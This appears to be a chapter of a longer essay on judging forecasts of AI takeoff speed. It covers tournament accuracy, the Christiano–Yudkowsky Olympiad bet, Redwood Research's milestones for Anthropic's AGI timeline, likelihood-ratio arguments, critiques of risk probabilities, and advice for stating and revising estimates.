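On climate technology, the experts did worse than the superforecasters. Their median forecast for the 2024 cost of hydrogen made with renewable electricity was $3.50 a kilogram, while the superforecasters' was $4.50. The actual cost was $7.50. The experts also expected machines to capture 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air that year, while the superforecasters expected 0.32 million. The actual amount was 0.01 million. Experts in both AI and climate technology expected more progress in their own field than the superforecasters did, but this made their forecasts more accurate only in AI.

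Individual forecasters from both groups failed to beat two simple rules, one that predicts no change and one that extends the current trend. The Forecasting Research Institute explains that many questions were about unlikely events, which didn't happen, or about quantities that change slowly. Such a record is a poor basis for judging takeoff forecasts, because a rule that always predicts no change assigns zero probability to a hard takeoff and would still score well until one happened.

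The median of everyone's forecasts was more accurate than individual forecasters by about one standard deviation, which is a good reason to combine estimates. But nearly everyone underestimated AI, and a median can't remove an error that most forecasters share.

In the tournament, forecasters' accuracy on the resolved questions was almost uncorrelated with their estimates of each long-term risk. Short-term accuracy therefore did not show whose long-term views to trust, which the organizers had hoped it would. Even a strong correlation would have been only indirect evidence about takeoff, because those estimates were about catastrophes.

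More of the tournament's questions will resolve in 2030, including whether Bostrom affirms that AGI exists. AI experts gave this a 9% chance and superforecasters 1%. A "yes" would favour the experts by a factor of 9, while a "no" would favour the superforecasters by a factor of less than 1.1. Either answer would mainly test forecasts of when AGI arrives. A useful test of takeoff forecasts needs a question about events before AGI on which people who expect fast and slow takeoffs disagree, and such questions are hard to find.

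### The Olympiad forecast

Yudkowsky and Christiano tried to find one in November 2021. They chose the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), a yearly contest in which the world's best school students attempt six problems.

In *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*, Christiano gave an 8% chance that an AI built before the contest would reach the gold-medal standard in at least one year from 2022 to 2025. Yudkowsky had said "at least 16%", which Christiano treated as 16%. If an AI reached the standard, the result would favour Yudkowsky by a factor of 2, or one "bit" of credit. If none did, it would favour Christiano by 92 to 84, a factor of about 1.1, or an eighth of a bit.

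Experimental models from Google and OpenAI reached the gold standard in July 2025. A commenter on Christiano's post reports that a prediction market on the question resolved to "yes", with Christiano's confirmation.

Christiano wrote in advance that a gold medal might raise his probability of a hard takeoff from 30% to 50%, because it would suggest that engineering effort matters more than the smooth growth of models. In odds, that is a move from 3:7 to 1:1, a likelihood ratio of about 2.3. If he gave the medal an 8% chance, then to be consistent he had to plan to lower his probability to about 28% without one, since 0.08 × 50% + 0.92 × 28.3% = 30%.

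He also wrote that the change would be smaller if AI won gold in only some of the years and couldn't solve the hardest problems. This condition seems to apply. *Hurtling through 2026*, a list of predictions that its writer graded during the year, notes that all the models failed the sixth problem in 2025. Epoch AI's *We didn’t learn much from the IMO* (2025) argues that the gold shows little about progress, because the five solved problems were no harder than ones AI could already solve. The sixth was much harder than anything AI had solved.

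Christiano thought the test was weak even before the result. He and Yudkowsky were optimistic about similar methods for proving theorems, so they weren't really disagreeing about how intelligence works. There was also almost no trend to extend, and companies had invested little in the field. His case for gradual progress is about areas with many competitors and a lot of money at stake. A commenter suggested multiplying Yudkowsky's weight by 1.05 instead of 2, since neither man had spent much time on the forecast. Christiano largely agreed that doubling it was unreasonable as general advice.

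The result also favoured forecasts from people on neither side. One commenter on the 2022 post gave a gold a 30% chance, and another thought most people working in deep learning would put it above 16%. The play-money prediction market stood at 58% before a trader pushed it down to 40%. Someone who expected gradual progress overall but rapid improvement in mathematics could have given the gold a higher probability than Yudkowsky did. The gold is therefore decent evidence that Christiano underestimated AI mathematics, but it should raise the odds of a hard takeoff by much less than a factor of 2.

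Yudkowsky and Christiano had looked for a better test, using a claim that Yudkowsky considered very unlikely, but found no clean disagreement that would resolve in time. Yudkowsky suggested several of Christiano's expectations that he thought less likely than Christiano did, including that the world economy would double within a four-year period before the world ends. Christiano was willing to bet on fast growth, but pointed out that Yudkowsky could win only once the end looked close. A bet on a hard takeoff has the same flaw, because the winner may have little time or reason to enjoy the money.

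### Milestones for Anthropic's forecast

A forecast with milestones can be checked several times before its final date. In March 2025, Anthropic told the US government that it expected "powerful AI", meaning systems that match or exceed Nobel Prize winners in most disciplines, in late 2026 or early 2027. Anthropic published few predictions of intermediate milestones, so Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, wrote some in late 2025.

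Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* works backwards from powerful AI in March 2027. It takes the sequence of events from *AI 2027* and compresses it into 60% of the time.

| Date | Speed-up of research engineers | What AI can do |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | 1.3 times | The starting point |
| March 2026 | 1.8 times | Most engineering tasks that take a day |
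| June 2026 | Almost 3 times | Most tasks that take two weeks |
| September 2026 | About 5 times | Most tasks that take many months |
| December 2026 | | Virtually all research engineering |
| February 2027 | | Virtually all AI research and development |
| March 2027 | | Powerful AI |

Redwood gave powerful AI by early 2027 only about a 6% chance, and assumed that Anthropic meant about 50%. If powerful AI arrives by then, that will favour Anthropic's forecast over Redwood's by a factor of about 8. If it doesn't, that will favour Redwood's by 94 to 50, or about 1.9. Anthropic never gave a number, and some of its wording suggested a lower probability. If it meant 25%, the second factor would be only 1.25. It is therefore difficult to hold a forecast against a company that said "we expect" without giving a number.

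So far, results on the list don't clearly favor either side. Redwood estimates the length of engineering task that AI can do inside a company by halving METR's time horizon. By May 2026 the best systems had reached a time horizon of about 16 hours on METR's tests, which halves to a working day of about eight hours, so the March milestone was roughly on schedule. Redwood had expected the trend to reach 16 hours only at the end of the year. But the September milestone looks badly missed, at least at OpenAI, which was then claiming success on well-defined tasks lasting a few days.

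The measure also fails for the most interesting milestones on the list. A two-week task inside a company corresponds to a horizon of about 160 hours on METR's tests, ten times the longest horizon those tests can reliably measure. Forecasters should check that the milestones they choose will still be measurable.

Vague wording also makes it hard to judge whether a prediction came true. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, predicted that AI would be writing 90% of code by some point between June and September 2025. Redwood thinks this didn't come true but calls the situation "somewhat complicated". *Hurtling through 2026* addresses the problem by giving a low and a high version of a milestone. In one high version, AI turns a one-paragraph prompt into a text adventure with ten hours of play as good as an admired existing game. The writer consulted two AI models, and both answered that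 this hadn't happened yet.

Redwood's list mostly tests a date. To test takeoff speed, a forecaster could attach predictions to levels of AI ability instead of to months. For example, someone who expects a hard takeoff might predict that research will go at least three times as fast once AI can reliably do month-long projects. If research is only 1.5 times as fast at that point, the forecaster should lower their probability of a hard takeoff, whether AI reaches that level in 2027 or 2035.

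### Arguing for a likelihood ratio

When nobody has stated odds in advance, someone has to argue for a likelihood ratio afterwards. Christiano did this in an online discussion when annual revenue from AI language models was roughly $1 billion. His claim was about whether scaling up deep learning would soon transform the world, not how fast a takeoff would be.

He pointed to AI systems doing real cognitive work and to the rapid growth of revenue and investment. He argued that these developments were practically certain to appear first if deep learning was going to be transformative. If it wasn't, he thought 25% was a generous estimate of the chance of seeing them. The likelihood ratio is 1 ÷ 0.25 = 4, and because the 25% was generous, he concluded that the evidence was worth more than a factor of 4.

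He said he had moved from 25% to 50%. That doubles the probability but triples the odds, from 1:3 to 1:1. A fourfold increase in the odds would have taken him to 57%.

Christiano's opponent in the debate, who expected a fast takeoff, disputed the 25%. He argued that translation alone was reportedly a $60 billion industry and people had used poor machine translation since the 1990s, so a billion dollars of revenue was likely even if language models would never transform the world. If the chance of seeing that revenue in that case was 80%, the ratio falls to 1.25, and someone who starts at 25% moves only to 29%. Christiano replied that some of what the systems could do, such as helping software engineers, hadn't been obvious beforehand. The two men agreed on what had happened but disagreed about how surprising it would have been if deep learning was going to level off.

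The critic also objected that his own view of takeoff implied nothing about this revenue, just as the conservation of energy implies nothing about how quickly tritium decays. Christiano thought this went too far. If ordinary AI transforms the world before AGI arrives, the takeoff is slow in Christiano's sense, so anyone who expects a fast one must expect the impact of earlier AI to stop short of that, and he wanted to know at what point.

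Suppose someone who expects a fast takeoff thinks annual AI revenue before AGI will level off somewhere between $1 billion and $10 trillion, with each of the four tenfold ranges equally likely. This person gives a 75% chance to revenue passing $10 billion and a 50% chance to it passing $100 billion, while someone who expects a gradual takeoff is nearly certain of both. Revenue passing $100 billion would then lower the odds of a fast takeoff relative to a gradual one by a factor of almost 2. It would not count against the view of someone who expects a fast takeoff but is sure revenue will level off above $1 trillion, though that person should be able to explain why the level has to be that high.

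### Whether to give a number at all

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor think estimates like these shouldn't guide governments. Their essay *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* is about human extinction, but most of it also applies to takeoff. They describe three ways to justify a probability to a sceptic.

A forecaster can estimate a probability by counting similar past events, as car insurers do, but critics of AI risk forecasts think nothing in the past resembles extinction by AI closely enough. A forecaster can also calculate from a reliable theory, as astronomers do when they use thousands of small asteroid impacts to estimate how often large ones occur. AI has no such theory, so forecasters rely on personal judgement, which these critics describe as "feelings dressed up as numbers".

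They argue that a good track record doesn't make the judgement reliable, because scoring hardly penalizes people who exaggerate very small risks. They imagine two forecasters who both know the true probability of every event, but one never gives a probability below 1%. Showing with 95% confidence that the other forecaster is better would take about a hundred million forecasts with a logarithmic score, and about a trillion with the Brier score.

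This argument matters less for takeoff, where many published estimates lie between 5% and 30%. At that level a few dozen cases would be enough to expose a large error, but there will be only one. The objection about theory applies more directly. Takeoff models have equations, but their most important inputs are guesses, and historical base rates vary enormously with the choice of reference class.

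Organizers sometimes avoid the long wait for results by paying forecasters to predict one another's answers, a method called reciprocal scoring. It worked about as well as ordinary scoring for forecasts of the effects of Covid-19 policies. Narayanan and Kapoor expect it to work badly when there is little evidence, because the published median from the last round becomes the obvious answer to give. If a panel's forecasters settled on the surveys' 10% for this reason, their estimates could converge without becoming more accurate.

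Narayanan and Kapoor's political argument is that governments owe an explanation to the people a policy burdens, and that a guess isn't a sufficient explanation for restricting activities such as the open release of AI models. They also worry about how officials interpret the numbers. Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, called herself a techno-optimist because she put the probability of AI doom at only 15%. Narayanan and Kapoor would use that term only for someone whose estimate was about a thousand times lower.

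Deciding whether to prepare for a hard takeoff implies a probability, even if nobody states one. Suppose preparing costs $1 billion and would prevent $20 billion of damage if a hard takeoff happened. Preparing is then worthwhile if the probability is above 5%. An official who looks only at expected costs and refuses to prepare is acting as if the probability were lower. Stating a number lets others challenge that assumption.

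Probabilities can also be useful for events that seem unique. Forecasters on Metaculus gave a Russian invasion of Ukraine 34% in mid-December 2021 and 70% on 11 February 2022, about two weeks before it happened. But those forecasters had evidence from troop movements and past wars, so their success is weak support for probabilities of a fast takeoff.

Narayanan and Kapoor accept forecasts of milestones and favour policies that help even if the risk is negligible. But they claim that restricting AI development would probably increase existential risk. One reader answered that if nobody can estimate the risk, it is hard to be confident about what raises it, and that a policy should also work if the risk turns out to be high. This seems right. The essay makes a strong case against treating any particular figure as established, but a much weaker case for acting as if the figure were low.

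Another reader pointed out that a low probability of disaster can depend on plans to prevent it, a problem that affects takeoff estimates in particular. If astronomers found an asteroid heading for Earth and were sure of deflecting it, the probability of disaster would be close to zero, but cancelling the deflection for that reason would be absurd. A low estimate for a hard takeoff may likewise assume that governments will slow AI down, in which case officials can't use it to argue that slowing down is unnecessary.

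### Single numbers, ranges and scenarios

A single probability doesn't show how much evidence is behind it. Lohn (2026), in *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, illustrates this with a six-sided die. Suppose you have seen three sides, one with a star and two blank. Based on those sides, the probability of rolling a star is 1/3. But only one of the six sides is known to have a star, which gives a lower bound of 1/6 that Lohn calls the Belief. As many as four sides could have stars, which gives an upper bound of 4/6 that he calls the Plausibility.

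He proposes that experts divide their confidence into three parts: certainty that an event will happen, certainty that it won't, and ignorance. For the die, these are 1/6, 2/6 and 3/6. Two experts who both give 25% can divide their confidence very differently.

| | Certain it will happen | Certain it won't | Ignorance |
|---|---|---|---|
| First expert | 25% | 75% | 0% |
| Second expert | 0.1% | 0.3% | 99.6% |

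An estimate for a hard takeoff might assign 5% to belief that it will happen, 35% to belief that it won't and 60% to ignorance. Splitting the ignorance in the same proportion as the beliefs gives a probability of 5 ÷ 40, or 12.5%, but counting all of it in favor gives an upper limit of 65%. Reporting all three parts is more informative than reporting only 12.5%. It doesn't solve the calibration problem, though, because nobody can check whether the ignorance should have been 60% or 30%, and an official still has to decide how to treat that ignorance.

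An ordinary range is easier to use. If the range is 8% to 30%, the $1 billion preparation is worthwhile throughout, so the exact figure doesn't affect the decision. If the preparation costs $4 billion, the threshold rises to 20%, which lies inside the range, so better evidence would be valuable. A single choice of this kind should be based on the average over the range. Someone who finds 1% and 19% equally believable should act on 10%, but expect to change their mind more easily than someone who is confident of 10%.

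Sarma and colleagues recommend treating AGI forecasts as military planners treat contingencies, by preparing for them without first agreeing on how likely they are. They suggest choosing scenarios that are plausible, consequential and demanding, and naming observations that would prompt a reassessment. Their examples of such observations are AI independently completing software projects that take several weeks, and AI substantially automating more than half of AI research.

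A scenario is probably the best format for working out what to do in a hard takeoff, because a plan needs a sequence of events and a percentage doesn't provide one. However, planners can't prepare for every scenario, and choosing among them requires at least a rough judgement of probability. A detailed scenario can also seem more likely than it is.

Forecasts can also change what happens. Sarma and colleagues give the example of Moore's Law, which began as an observation about chips and became a target for the industry. A widely believed forecast of a hard takeoff could attract investment that brings one closer, or lead governments to prevent it. If governments did prevent it, the forecast would look wrong partly because people had acted on it.

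### Stating and revising an estimate

A forecaster can make an estimate of a hard takeoff much easier to criticize and revise by stating it in full, although this won't make it verifiable. A full statement might read: "If AI that can do all cognitive work as well as a professional arrives by 2040, and no government slows development, I give a 15% chance that AI far better than humans at all such work follows within twelve months. I could be persuaded of anything from 5% to 30%."

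- Give the probability of AGI by that date separately, so that news about the date doesn't automatically change the estimate of speed.
- Say where the number came from. A model's output, a judgement adjusted from someone else's figure and a quick guess, as Tomasik calls most of his, deserve different weight.
- Write down in advance what would change the estimate, by how much, and how likely it is, as Christiano did for the Olympiad.
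- For each new observation, estimate how likely it was before a soft takeoff as well as before a hard one.
- Count related results, such as test scores that rose because of the same training method, only once.
- Keep the old number, the new number, the date and the exact wording together, to avoid the kind of confusion found in Anthis's log.
- Lower the estimate when a predicted sign of a fast takeoff fails to appear on time, even if there is a good excuse. The excuse may justify a smaller reduction, but it rarely justifies none.
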